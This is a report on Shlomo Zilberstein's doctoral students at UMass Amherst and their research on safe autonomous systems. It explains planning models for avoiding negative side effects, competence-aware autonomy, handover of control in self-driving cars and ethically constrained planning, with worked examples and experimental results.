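# Shlomo Zilberstein's doctoral students and their work on safe autonomous systems

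## Zilberstein's laboratory, its students and the planning models they share

Shlomo Zilberstein is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can choose its actions ahead of time. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1993 under Stuart Russell, moved to Amherst the same year, and directs the Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab there. He is best known for his work on planning under limited time and planning for teams of machines. From 2014 on, he and his doctoral students also worked on safety. They studied how a machine should hand control to a person, avoid damage its designers never described to it, recognize the limits of its own abilities, and follow a moral principle.

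This report covers nine of Zilberstein's doctoral students: Daniel Bernstein, Christopher Amato, Akshat Kumar, Marek Petrik, Kyle Wray, Luis Pineda, Sandhya Saisubramanian, Justin Svegliato and Connor Basich. Some left Amherst before the safety work began, and others helped create it. Their later careers can show whether that work continues outside the laboratory.

### The founding question

In textbook decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the best expected result. Zilberstein's UMass Amherst faculty profile, *Shlomo Zilberstein*, starts from the problem that finding the best action is impossible in most practical settings. For example, an office robot with 20 parcels to deliver has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible delivery orders, and comparing them delays the deliveries. This raises the question of what "rational" means for an agent that lacks the knowledge or the computing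 power to work out what is best.

Zilberstein's doctoral thesis, *Operational Rationality through Compilation of Anytime Algorithms*, approached the question through computing time. An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer early and improves it as it runs. A second program, the meta-level control, monitors the algorithm and stops it when the expected improvement no longer justifies the extra time. Such an agent uses its time rationally, even if its final action is not the best one possible. Large systems contain many anytime algorithms and must divide computing time among them. According to an abstract on the lab's UMass Amherst research page, Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1996 that finding the best division is NP-complete in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, but that efficient local methods find it for a large class of programs.

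The founding question covers shortages of both computing power and knowledge. Zilberstein's early work dealt mainly with limited computing power, while most of the safety work deals with limited knowledge, because a robot with gaps in its model of the world can do harm no matter how long it computes.

### A delivery robot and its models

Nearly everything the group wrote uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which models a decision problem with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards or costs. Zilberstein has worked with Amherst colleagues on robots that deliver packages in offices (UMass Amherst, *Shlomo Zilberstein Featured as October Spotlight Scholar*, 2025), so such a robot can serve as the example.

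Suppose the robot is in the mailroom with a parcel for an office at the far end of the building. The state records where the robot is and whether it still has the parcel. Two corridors lead to the office. The short one takes 2 minutes, but one time in five the door at its end is shut, and the robot, which has no arm, must turn round and take another way, for 8 minutes more. The long corridor always takes 5 minutes. If cost is time, the lowest expected cost V from a state s satisfies

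V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. From the mailroom, the short corridor takes 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 minutes on average and the long one takes 5, so the robot should choose the short one.

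The solution of an MDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. In this example, the policy is to take the short corridor from the mailroom and to turn back and go round if a door is shut. A fixed route would not include an action for the shut door.

If a desk covered with loose papers stood in the short corridor, the robot would scatter them as it passed. The state has no entry for papers, so the model assigns no penalty for scattering them, and the policy remains optimal under that model. The scattering is a negative side effect, which is an undesirable effect of an agent's actions that its model of the task leaves out. Taking the long corridor would leave the papers undisturbed but add 1.4 minutes, a delay the robot's owner might well accept.

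The shut door raises a different problem. A passer-by could open it, but to plan on that help, the robot needs some model of how long people take to arrive and how often nobody comes, as well as a model of the corridors.

An MDP also assumes that the agent always observes the true state. Amato's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Increasing Scalability in Algorithms for Centralized and Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses two models that drop this assumption. In one of them, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation, which may be misleading. If the door is glass and the camera often misses it, the robot has to act on a probability that the door is open.

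The decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, adds more agents. If two robots now share the deliveries, they have one common reward, but each sees only its own corridor and must choose its actions from its own past observations. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each robot, that must work well together. In a Dec-MDP, which is a special case, the two robots' combined observations reveal the full state.

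The first paper on decentralized planning, presented in 2000, came out of work by Bernstein, then Zilberstein's doctoral student, according to UMass Amherst's *Zilberstein Receives 2025 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award for Multi-Agent Planning Research*. Bernstein and Zilberstein published the journal version in 2002 with Robert Givan and Neil Immerman. It proved that finding the best policies is vastly harder for two or more agents with separate views than for one, according to a UMass Amherst news item about the recognition that the journal *Mathematics of Operations Research* gave the paper.

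### The turn to safety

In June 2014, the US National Science Foundation (2014) began a five-year, $1.2 million grant for research on planning for semi-autonomous systems, which act alone in some situations and rely on a person in others. The main application was driving, and the researchers planned to test their work in two realistic driving simulators. According to the project description, the planners needed to allow for drivers who were slow or distracted, or who misread the plan.

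The vocabulary comes from *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015), a short paper that the grant supported. Zilberstein argued that many machines people call autonomous are semi-autonomous, but their planning leaves out the human help they need. A robot vacuum cleaner stuck in a corner, for example, needs a person to free it, but its planner doesn't represent people. He wanted planners that account for human help and the uncertainty that comes with it.

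Such a machine must stay in what Zilberstein defined as a live state, meaning that it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. It is at a dead end when even help would come too late. A Mars rover waiting for instructions is in a live state if its battery is charged, but at a dead end if the battery is drained and it cannot recharge. Zilberstein called a system strong if it includes human help in its plans and always stays safe while waiting for that help, assuming the help eventually comes. This guarantee is only as reliable as the model of human behavior behind it, and he acknowledged that those models were poor.

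He proposed planning for the live state first and for low cost second. This is a lexicographic preference, a strict ranking of objectives in which a lower one is pursued only as far as the higher one allows. Its practical advantage is that a planner short of time may be able to rule out every nearby dead end even when it can't work out every step to the goal. In 2015 this was a hypothesis, and the paper reported no experiments. A year later, *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, by Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, gave a formal model of the handover between car and driver. They tested the model in a driving simulator, according to DSIAC's *Advancing Self-Driving Car Design, Other Shared Human* (2016).

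Saisubramanian's 2019 thesis plan, *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making*, dealt with "a known set of risks". By August 2020 she had moved on to side effects, harms that the agent's model does not contain. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives an overview of them. The methods that followed kept the strict ranking of the 2015 proposal, but they put the assigned task first, where the proposal had ranked safety above cost. The agent reduces side effects only within a slack, the largest loss on the main task that its designers accept. The delivery robot would need a slack of at least 1.4 minutes to avoid scattering the papers. Putting the task first is easier to defend when the harm is scattered papers than when it is a dead end, since most people will put up with a small mess to get their parcels.

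In 2020, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues introduced the idea of competence to the group's papers in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. They define competence as the level of autonomy that is best for a system in a given situation, and the system learns it from human feedback. In 2021, Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Zilberstein published a method for ethical compliance that optimizes a task only over policies that satisfy a stated moral principle. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at AAAI, one of the main conferences in artificial intelligence.

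Zilberstein's current safety project returns to multi-agent problems. With Eugene Bagdasarian, an Amherst specialist in the security and privacy of AI systems, he is developing a way for AI agents to judge how trustworthy other agents are and adjust their own behavior. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funds the project, and Schmidt Sciences' *Shlomo Zilberstein* places it in a program called Science of Trustworthy AI. The older multi-agent work used Dec-POMDPs, which give every agent the same reward, so none has a reason to deceive another. The new project can't rely on a shared reward, because its agents must decide whom to trust.

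The planning research continued alongside this work. Zilberstein received the 2025 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award for his work on decentralized MDPs, and the citation did not mention side effects, competence or ethics.

### The nine students

Four of the nine had their doctorates before the 2014 grant. Bernstein finished in 2005. Amato's thesis, from May 2010, thanks Bernstein, Petrik and Kumar for conversations in the lab, so the four belonged to one overlapping generation. Petrik finished in September 2010 with *Optimization-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Petrik, 2010). Kumar began in 2007 and graduated in 2013. According to his research statement (Kumar, 2025), he spent his doctorate looking for algorithms that would solve Dec-POMDPs and related problems at larger scale.

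The other five took part in the lab's shift toward safety to varying degrees. Wray and Pineda were graduate students when they wrote about the handover between car and driver. Saisubramanian led the side-effect papers. Svegliato contributed to both the competence and the ethics work, but his dissertation was about metareasoning, the control of an agent's own computation, which is the lab's oldest subject. Basich focused his whole doctorate on competence, from an early summary, *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, to his thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023).

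The table's last column gives the most recent post that a primary source confirms, with a year if that source is a dated page. Cells are blank where no primary source confirms a post.

| Student | Thesis | Year | Safety turn | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Bernstein | | 2005 | Before | |
| Christopher Amato | *Increasing Scalability in Algorithms for Centralized and Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* | 2010 | Before | Northeastern University |
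| Marek Petrik | *Optimization-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming* | 2010 | Before | University of New Hampshire |
| Akshat Kumar | | 2013 | Before | Singapore Management University (2025) |
| Kyle Wray | | | Within | Alliance Innovation Lab Silicon Valley, Nissan (2022) |
| Luis Pineda | | | Within | |
| Sandhya Saisubramanian | | | Within | Oregon State University |
| Justin Svegliato | | | Within | University of California, Berkeley (2022) |
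| Connor Basich | *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* | 2023 | Within | |

### What counts as carrying the agenda forward

A former student carries the agenda forward by working on one of its problems without Zilberstein, as Saisubramanian and her own students would if they found a new way to keep the delivery robot from scattering papers. A former student can also pursue the same theme with quite different methods. For example, a study of when a chatbot should pass a question to a person is still about a machine's competence, even if it contains no MDP. The agenda also spreads when researchers with no tie to the group extend its methods, test them or build them into a product. A citation in a list of related work is much weaker evidence that the agenda has spread.

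Using the same mathematics does not by itself connect a piece of work to the lab's research on safety. Markov decision processes (MDPs) are far older than the Amherst lab, and half of robotics and most of reinforcement learning use them. The paper on decentralized control has more than 2,000 citations, but work that builds on it, such as a planner that sends taxis around a city, may have nothing to do with safety.

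*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) shows that the collaboration outlasted the students' time in the lab, but not that other institutions adopted the idea independently. Zilberstein is the last author, and the work had begun at Amherst by 2020. The paper lists Svegliato at Berkeley and Wray at the Nissan laboratory. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded, announced the paper as its own news under the same title (CHAI, 2022).

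Nissan is harder to classify. Its experimental autonomous vehicles in the United States and Japan have run MODIA, a system from Zilberstein's research that handles encounters with many cars and pedestrians at once. This is use outside a university, but the company was also Zilberstein's research partner and Wray's employer. It would count as spread of the safety agenda if Nissan's engineers had also adopted the methods for handing over control or for learning competence, and continued that work independently.

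## Side effects: Sandhya Saisubramanian's work from Amherst to Oregon State

Sandhya Saisubramanian, now an assistant professor at Oregon State University, came to study side effects through reduced models, which leave out detail so that a planner can work faster. Her publications include a 2019 workshop paper on the side effects of planning with such models, and her Amherst dissertation is titled *Reliable Decision-Making with Imprecise Models*. Designers of reduced models know which details they have dropped, whereas her later work deals with details that nobody thought to include.

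Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and several groups had already proposed remedies by 2020, when Saisubramanian and colleagues surveyed the remedies. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed an agent that first looks for a plan that changes nothing a person might want left alone. If it finds none, it asks which changes are acceptable. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalized the agent for moving the world away from a baseline state. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalized changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

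Penalties like those Krakovna and Turner proposed can work before anyone has complained, which helps when the damage is permanent. However, they can also penalize welcome changes. A delivery robot penalized for any change would avoid tidying a desk as much as scattering the papers on it. Saisubramanian's approach learns from people which effects they mind.

### Planning within a slack

Saisubramanian developed the method with Zilberstein and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research. They introduced it in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), which won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, and described it more fully in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022). They assume that the robot's model is good enough for its task but may omit anything else. They also limit the method to side effects that are unwelcome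 but not dangerous, show up immediately, and don't stop the robot from finishing its task.

The robot begins by planning for its task alone, which gives the lowest expected task cost, V₁*. It then collects feedback on which actions do harm. From this feedback, a statistical model called a random forest predicts a penalty for every state and action, including those the feedback did not cover. Finally, the robot plans again. It looks for the policy π with the lowest expected penalty V_N among those that keep the task cost within the slack δ:

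minimize V_N(π) subject to V₁(π) ≤ V₁* + δ

In her talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian gave the example of a task with an optimal cost of 10 and a slack of 5. Any policy that costs between 10 and 15 is acceptable, and the robot should choose the one that does the least harm. Keeping task cost and harm as separate objectives also means that nobody has to convert harm, such as a dirty rug, into an equivalent number of minutes.

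The planner enforces the limit one action at a time. Let Q₁(s, a) be the expected task cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally for the task from then on. When the planner turns to side effects, it considers only the actions

A₂(s) = { a : Q₁(s, a) − minₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) ≤ (1 − γ)δ }

Here γ is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later losses count for less. If the robot gives up η at every step, its total loss is η + γη + γ²η + …, or η / (1 − γ). Setting η to (1 − γ)δ therefore keeps the total within δ even if every action uses its full allowance.

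That guarantee is strict. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, a slack of 5 allows a loss of only 0.25 at any one decision. The delivery robot takes its whole loss at one decision, when it chooses the long corridor. A limit on the trip's total time would allow that choice with a slack of 1.4 minutes, while the action-by-action rule would need about 28.

The rule comes from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015), in which Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib say that users can relax the bound in practice. Ranking objectives strictly was already an old idea in planning, and Mouaddib had applied it to MDPs in 2004. Wray and colleagues added the slack and let the ranking depend on the state. In their example, a tired driver wants roads where the car can drive itself, regardless of delay, while an alert driver wants a route within a few minutes of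 the fastest. They also proved that a weighted sum of the objectives cannot always reproduce the policy that such a ranking selects.

Their planner needed every objective in advance. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein showed how a robot could learn the second objective after deployment, and how to calculate the slack it would need. Their method runs the planner twice, once as usual and once with every harmful action disabled. The difference in cost between the two plans is the smallest slack that avoids all harm. If the second run finds no plan, the harm is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

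This calculation doesn't account for how much each increase in slack reduces harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which a slack of half the optimal cost removes all harm, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of only 3, which many users would accept.

### What each kind of feedback teaches

The team tested the method in two simulated worlds, each a 15-by-15 grid. In one, a robot pushed a box to a goal and received a penalty of 5 or 10 for dragging it over certain surfaces. In the other, a car received a penalty of 5 for splashing water by driving fast through a puddle, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. The team compared several forms of feedback, and each distorted what the robot learned differently.

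| Feedback | What the robot receives | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for a randomly chosen action | People can rarely put an exact number on harm |
| Strict approval | A "no" to every harmful action | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | A "no" to severe harm only | The robot never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | A better action whenever the person steps in | The robot assumes all other actions in that state are harmful, and the person must watch constantly |
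| Demonstrations | Complete runs of the task by a person | The robot assumes its own action is harmful wherever the person acted differently, and learns nothing about places the person did not visit |
| Exploration | The penalties it incurs by trying actions | The data cluster around its usual route, and trying things out can be unsafe |

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval cut the penalty substantially after 500 samples, but demonstrations did not always help, even when there were more of them. Strict approval did worse when some harm was unavoidable, because the robot could not tell which option was less harmful. The team also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. More slack generally reduced harm, and the task cost rose only slightly.

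They used a version of Krakovna's method as a baseline. It did badly with a learned model of harm, but with a perfect model it sometimes came close to the best possible result. The team had to adapt the method to a problem it was not designed for, so the comparison is weak evidence against penalties for change in general.

The most serious weakness appeared when they removed the surface type from the robot's description of the world. The robot then received conflicting feedback about what looked like the same action and learned poorly. The delivery robot has this problem because its state has no entry for papers. It could learn to avoid one spot in the short corridor, but not that papers were the reason. If someone moved the desk, the robot would avoid an empty spot and scatter the papers somewhere else.

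### Rearranging the room

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's second approach, environment shaping, changes the robot's surroundings rather than its model. Companies already do this to make robots work better. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare. To avoid side effects, a person might cover a rug or move a vase.

The robot plans for its task and shows the person a few sample runs. The person estimates the harm and, if it is more than they will tolerate, picks the most valuable change to the room, where value is the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change. The robot then plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer do its task within its slack, the person undoes the change and tries another. The process stops when the harm is tolerable, no changes are left to try, or no remaining change is worth its cost.

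Some changes to the environment don't affect the robot's plan. A protective sheet over the rug prevents the damage, and the robot can push its box along the same path. This also works when harm is otherwise unavoidable, such as when rugs cover the entire floor.

In the box-pushing world, which offered 24 possible changes, five sample runs were enough to find a change that prevented all harm. In the driving world, filling potholes or lowering speed limits prevented all harm after ten runs, if the person considered every option. Learning from feedback failed in both worlds, but it was tested under unfavorable conditions. The robot's state lacked the relevant features, and in the box-pushing test the robot had no slack, so it ignored any feedback that would have lengthened its route. The tests show that shaping can succeed where feedback can't, but not which is better when both are possible.

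Both approaches depend on people's patience. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shannon Roberts surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked about a robot vacuum that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that takes potholes too fast or brakes sharply, and got 183 valid responses for each. According to Saisubramanian, respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible. They were generally willing to help and found giving feedback the simplest way. They would also accept a longer route, particularly from the car, since human drivers also go out of their way to avoid bumps. These answers support the idea of slack, although people may be less patient with real side effects than they say in a survey.

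### Harm that robots cause together

Saisubramanian continued to publish with Zilberstein after she moved to Oregon. One paper, co-written with Akshat Kumar, examined side effects that depend on a sequence of actions. Another, a 2024 paper led by Moumita Choudhury, dealt with side effects in teams of robots.

At Oregon State, Saisubramanian worked on the team problem with her student Pulkit Rustagi, without Zilberstein as an author. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) deals with robots that are harmless individually but cause side effects together. For example, one robot carrying a large shelf can pass through a narrow warehouse corridor without bothering anyone, but several at once keep people out. They argued that Choudhury's method, which coordinates the robots through a network of constraints, would be too slow for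 large teams.

In their approach, each robot first plans for its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots, so that each can plan again separately, with its task still ranked first. To divide the penalty, the algorithm, called RECON, asks how much lower it would have been if one robot had differed in a relevant way, such as by carrying a smaller shelf. For robot i in joint state s,

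bᵢ = ½ [ R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′) ]

Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ

Bᵢ is robot i's share of the blame, R(s) is the joint penalty, and R* is the largest possible penalty. The minimum is over the states s′ that robot i could have brought about by changing only those relevant features, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose R* is 10, the current penalty is 6, and there are two robots. The first could have reduced the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, and the second could not have reduced it at all. Their values of b are 7 and 5, so the first gets 3.5 of the penalty and the second gets 2.5. The robot that could have prevented more harm gets more blame, as intended, but the blameless one still gets a large share. Because R* appears in every robot's b, no robot can receive more than about twice the blame of another in the same state.

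RECON still worked well in the tests. In three simulated worlds, it and its variants reduced harm more than the other methods did, even though only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the basic version took 4 minutes in an underwater world and 205 minutes in a kitchen. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran two small wheeled robots on an indoor course where some harm was unavoidable. The rate of side effects was 40.33% when the robots planned only for their tasks and 10.33% when they used a version of RECON that predicts penalties for new situations.

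One baseline was based on a proposal from outside the group, by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, that an agent weigh its own reward against its effect on others. Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted it for robots that act simultaneously, and on the indoor course it scored 46.83%, worse than taking no precautions. Alamdari and colleagues had treated other agents as part of the environment, so the test was far from the setting they had designed it for. RECON also had an advantage because its central monitor starts with information about what counts as harm, whereas learning this was the main difficulty in the Amherst work.

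### Rankings that depend on the place

The Amherst method always puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects, so Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein excluded dangerous side effects from its scope. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the order of priorities change with context. In one example, an underwater robot carrying chemical samples puts delivery first in open water but puts avoiding damage ahead of delivery near coral.

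Wray's 2015 model already allowed different rankings in different parts of the world. Rustagi and colleagues objected that designers had to draw the boundaries by hand and had no way to fix plans that clashed. For example, if the plan for one zone sends a robot east across a boundary and the plan for the next zone sends it back west, the robot will go back and forth forever and never deliver anything.

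Their planner makes a separate plan for each context, joins the plans, and checks for places from which the robot can never reach its goal. If it finds any, it revises only the plan for the least important context involved. If that isn't enough, it moves to the next most important context, and so on. They proved that this method finds a plan with no such places whenever one exists.

With a correct map of which context applies where, the robot reached its goal in every simulated trial. An adaptation of Wray's planner did so in 39% of trials in the underwater world, 28% in a warehouse and 89% in a taxi world. When the robot had to infer the map from ten expert runs, it still reached the goal in 97% of underwater trials and 96% of warehouse trials, but in only 63% of taxi trials, with wide variation. A wrong map could also create a danger that the original method did not, because a robot that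 mistakes coral for open water will put delivery first where it shouldn't.

### Choosing how to ask

Anand and Saisubramanian's *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) combines different kinds of feedback, which the 2022 paper had left for future work. The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions where feedback has shown its predictions to be wrong. It chooses among formats such as approval, corrections, rankings and the direction of a person's gaze, based on how informative each format has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to answer. It also gives a bonus to formats it has seldom used.

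The method matched or outperformed the alternatives in four simulated worlds. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated most of the feedback and assumed it was always accurate, so they have not yet shown that the method works with a distracted or inconsistent person.

They also replaced the slack with a weighted sum that gives the task and the side effects fixed weights, which removes the limit on how much task performance the robot may give up. In one of the worlds, the average task cost rose from 36 for a robot that ignored side effects to 63. It was 54 even for a robot with perfect knowledge of the harm. Both increases exceed the 15% slack that the Amherst team used in some tests.

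### The Oregon State program

Saisubramanian's largest current project uses slack again. It is funded by a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career researchers, which she won in 2026. Oregon State University's *Sandhya Saisubramanian receives NSF CAREER award* describes a five-year project on "introspective autonomy", meaning robots that check whether their knowledge is good enough and work out what information they lack. The project includes slack, environment shaping and rankings that change with the context. For example, a robot vacuum might leave a strip of floor dirty to avoid splashing a wall. Her group plans to test the methods on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and cyclists on campus, and on a robotic arm that wipes kitchen counters.

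Introspective autonomy, which the university presents as a new paradigm, shares its name and part of its program with an earlier project. Zilberstein and Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, led that project while Saisubramanian was a student, and she was on the team. The page for it at Biswas's laboratory, AMRL's *Introspective Autonomy*, lists learning from human feedback about side effects among the project's aims. The three still work together. *No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) describes their joint project with Houssam Abbas of Oregon State on robots that behave as their designers expect.

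Saisubramanian's work with Rustagi and Anand carries the agenda forward. Without Zilberstein, they extended the Amherst method to harm that robots cause jointly and to places where safety should outrank the task. They built on the lexicographic model that Wray and Zilberstein had extended, and have tested their work only in simulation and on small robots indoors.

Saisubramanian's Intelligent and Reliable Autonomous Systems (IRAS) group also builds models that predict how crops will develop. This is the group's work closest to everyday use. One model now runs on AgWeatherNet, a weather service for farmers, where it is available to 26,000 growers in the Pacific Northwest.

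## Competence and ethical compliance: Wray, Pineda, Basich and Svegliato

In Saisubramanian's methods, people teach a robot what to avoid while it works alone. Wray, Pineda, Basich and Svegliato worked with Zilberstein on when a machine should leave a job to a person and how it can rule out plans on moral grounds.

### Handing over the wheel

A car that can drive itself only on well-mapped roads must return the wheel before it leaves them, and its driver may be looking at a phone. In their 2016 model of this handover, Wray and colleagues made control of the car part of the planning problem. Each state records who is driving as well as where the car is, and each action specifies who should drive next. If driver d tries to hand over to another driver d̂ while taking action a, the probability of arriving in state s′ with d′ at the wheel is

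P(s′, d′) = T_d(s′ | s, a) × ρ(d′ | s, d, d̂)

T_d describes how driver d moves the car, and ρ is the probability that the attempted handover leaves d′ in control. Control never passes to another driver unless the plan specifies a handover.

A second model computes ρ. It is a POMDP because the car has only noisy sensors to tell whether the driver is paying attention. Its states include the time left, the last message and the driver's condition. The car can send increasingly insistent messages, at the risk of annoying the driver, or give up and pull over. The route planner then uses the results, so it can avoid roads where the handover would probably fail.

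In this model, a state is live if the current driver can handle the road. Wray and colleagues showed that the combined planner keeps a capable driver in control, and they tested it on road maps of 10 cities. The guarantee holds only if the car can always abandon a handover safely, which is doubtful in a tunnel or on a road with no shoulder. The designer must also specify in advance which roads the car can handle.

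### Learning when to ask

Basich's competence-aware system learns where it can act alone. It has three parts. The domain model is an MDP with a goal and costs. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and where the system may use each one. The feedback model predicts how a person will react and what their help will cost them. Basich and colleagues mostly used four levels:

| Level | What the person does | Feedback |
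|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | None |
| Verified autonomy | Answers a request for permission | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches and takes over if necessary | Override or none |
| Unsupervised autonomy | Nothing | None |

The planner chooses an action and a level together. The system's competence χ for action a in state s is the level l with the lowest expected cost, given the person's true pattern of feedback λ_H:

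χ(s, a) = argminₗ q(s, (a, l); λ_H)

Here q includes the cost of finishing the task as well as the cost of human help. The highest level of autonomy that a person permits is not always the best one. In a driving simulation in *Competence-Aware Systems*, taking the wheel cost the person 10 units and supervising cost 1, and an override cost the system another 10. If the driver overrides a maneuver 20% of the time, supervision costs an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units, so the car should go ahead under supervision. If the driver overrides it 95% of the time, supervision costs 10.5 units, so the car should hand over the wheel.

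The system starts with a cautious set of permitted levels. It treats each response from the person as a labeled example and learns to predict later responses. When a forbidden level looks more efficient, the system may ask for permission to try it, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. If the initial permissions were acceptable to the person, the system never uses a level that the person would reject.

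Basich and colleagues proved that the system eventually settles on the best level everywhere, whatever it first expected of the person. The proof assumes that the system keeps encountering every combination of state and action, and that a chain of permitted levels connects its starting level to the best one. It also assumes that the person is nearly consistent and that their pattern of feedback depends only on the current situation and does not change over time.

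They tested the method on a simulated robot delivering packages across a campus. The robot had to cross roads and open doors whose colors meant different things in different buildings. At these obstacles, it could at first only ask for approval or leave the action to a person. The table shows how it learned to make one delivery.

| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
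| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

By the end, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was using the best level in almost every state it could still reach on that delivery. Across the whole campus, it used the best level in about 90% of states, because it had stopped visiting many places. When the destinations varied, it came close to 100% across the campus after 450 deliveries and about 375 pieces of feedback. All the feedback came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to spend extra time training it.

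### When good feedback looks random

The method depends heavily on the supervisor. It defines competence for the robot and supervisor together, so a supervisor who distrusts a capable robot makes it less competent by definition. Too much trust is more dangerous, because if the robot wrongly models a crossing as safe and the supervisor keeps approving it, the robot can learn to cross without asking.

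Basich and colleagues suggested a training period for supervisors and standard criteria for feedback. They later simulated a supervisor who was 60% consistent at first but improved with every trip. The system learned about as fast as it did with supervisors who were 90% or 100% consistent throughout. A supervisor who stayed at 80% had to give roughly twice as much feedback. The result is encouraging if supervisors improve, but a real one might instead grow bored and stop watching closely.

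Even a careful supervisor can seem inconsistent to a robot. Suppose the robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and its model doesn't distinguish the two kinds. A person who correctly approves only the push doors will appear to answer at random. The robot will still settle on a level of autonomy, but probably a low one, so it will keep asking for help with doors it could open.

Data from a prototype self-driving car showed how hard it is to list everything that matters to a supervisor. *Competence-Aware Systems* compares two safety drivers' overrides with 11 features in the car's model. The features that predicted one driver's overrides often did not predict the other's. The paper reports in its text that every correlation was within ±0.4, although its table includes one of −0.549. Either way, no single feature explained much of the drivers' behavior.

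Basich addresses this by letting the system add missing features to its model. The system looks for states in which it has plenty of feedback but still can't predict the human's response with confidence. It then searches the features that its sensors track but its planner doesn't use, and adds those that most improve its predictions. For example, a driver may take over because cars are waiting behind, even though they don't affect the maneuver's safety. Once the planner includes the waiting cars, the system can better predict when the driver will take over.

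The team tested this on simulated drivers with different habits. In an overtaking task, the system chose the right level in all or nearly all the states it visited after fewer than 50 pieces of feedback. Without the extra features, it often left the driving to the person when it could have driven. Adding features would help Saisubramanian's delivery robot only if its sensors could already detect the papers on the desk. Similarly, a car that can't detect black ice can't add ice to its model, although it can still learn that people take over on certain roads.

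Basich's thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, relaxed other assumptions. One extension handles several operators with different abilities, whose condition can change during the work, and keeps the original guarantees. Another allows for people who react to what they expect the robot to do next. If an operator brakes because the car seems about to pull out, the system should not treat the braking as a judgment of what the car was doing at that moment.

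A robot can also learn about its limits from its own mistakes. Sadegh Rabiee, in Biswas's group in Texas, worked with Basich, Wray and Zilberstein on introspective perception, in which a robot learns to predict errors in its vision. They represent competence as a set of probabilities for different kinds of failure, and the robot plans its path to avoid the likely ones. The robot depends less on a supervisor's judgment as a result, but the method covers only failures caused by perception.

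Svegliato approached safety through metareasoning, the subject of his dissertation. In 2022, he, Basich, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein described a system that runs a separate process for each safety concern alongside the main task. Each process recommends changes to the machine's behavior, and another component resolves conflicts between the recommendations. They designed the system to reduce danger with little disruption to the task, and tested it on a simulated planetary rover.

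### Moral principles as constraints

A competence-aware system can respect an ethical limit if someone builds it into the permitted levels of autonomy, but it has no general way to represent a moral theory. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein supplied one in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. They objected to the simplest approach, adding moral penalties to the reward. A small change in the reward can greatly change behavior, and using a single score again requires converting harm into minutes.

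Their system keeps the two apart. A decision model, usually an MDP, describes the task. An ethical context holds the morally relevant information, such as which states are forbidden. A moral principle ρ then labels every policy as moral or immoral, and the planner looks for the best policy among the moral ones:

maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π) = true

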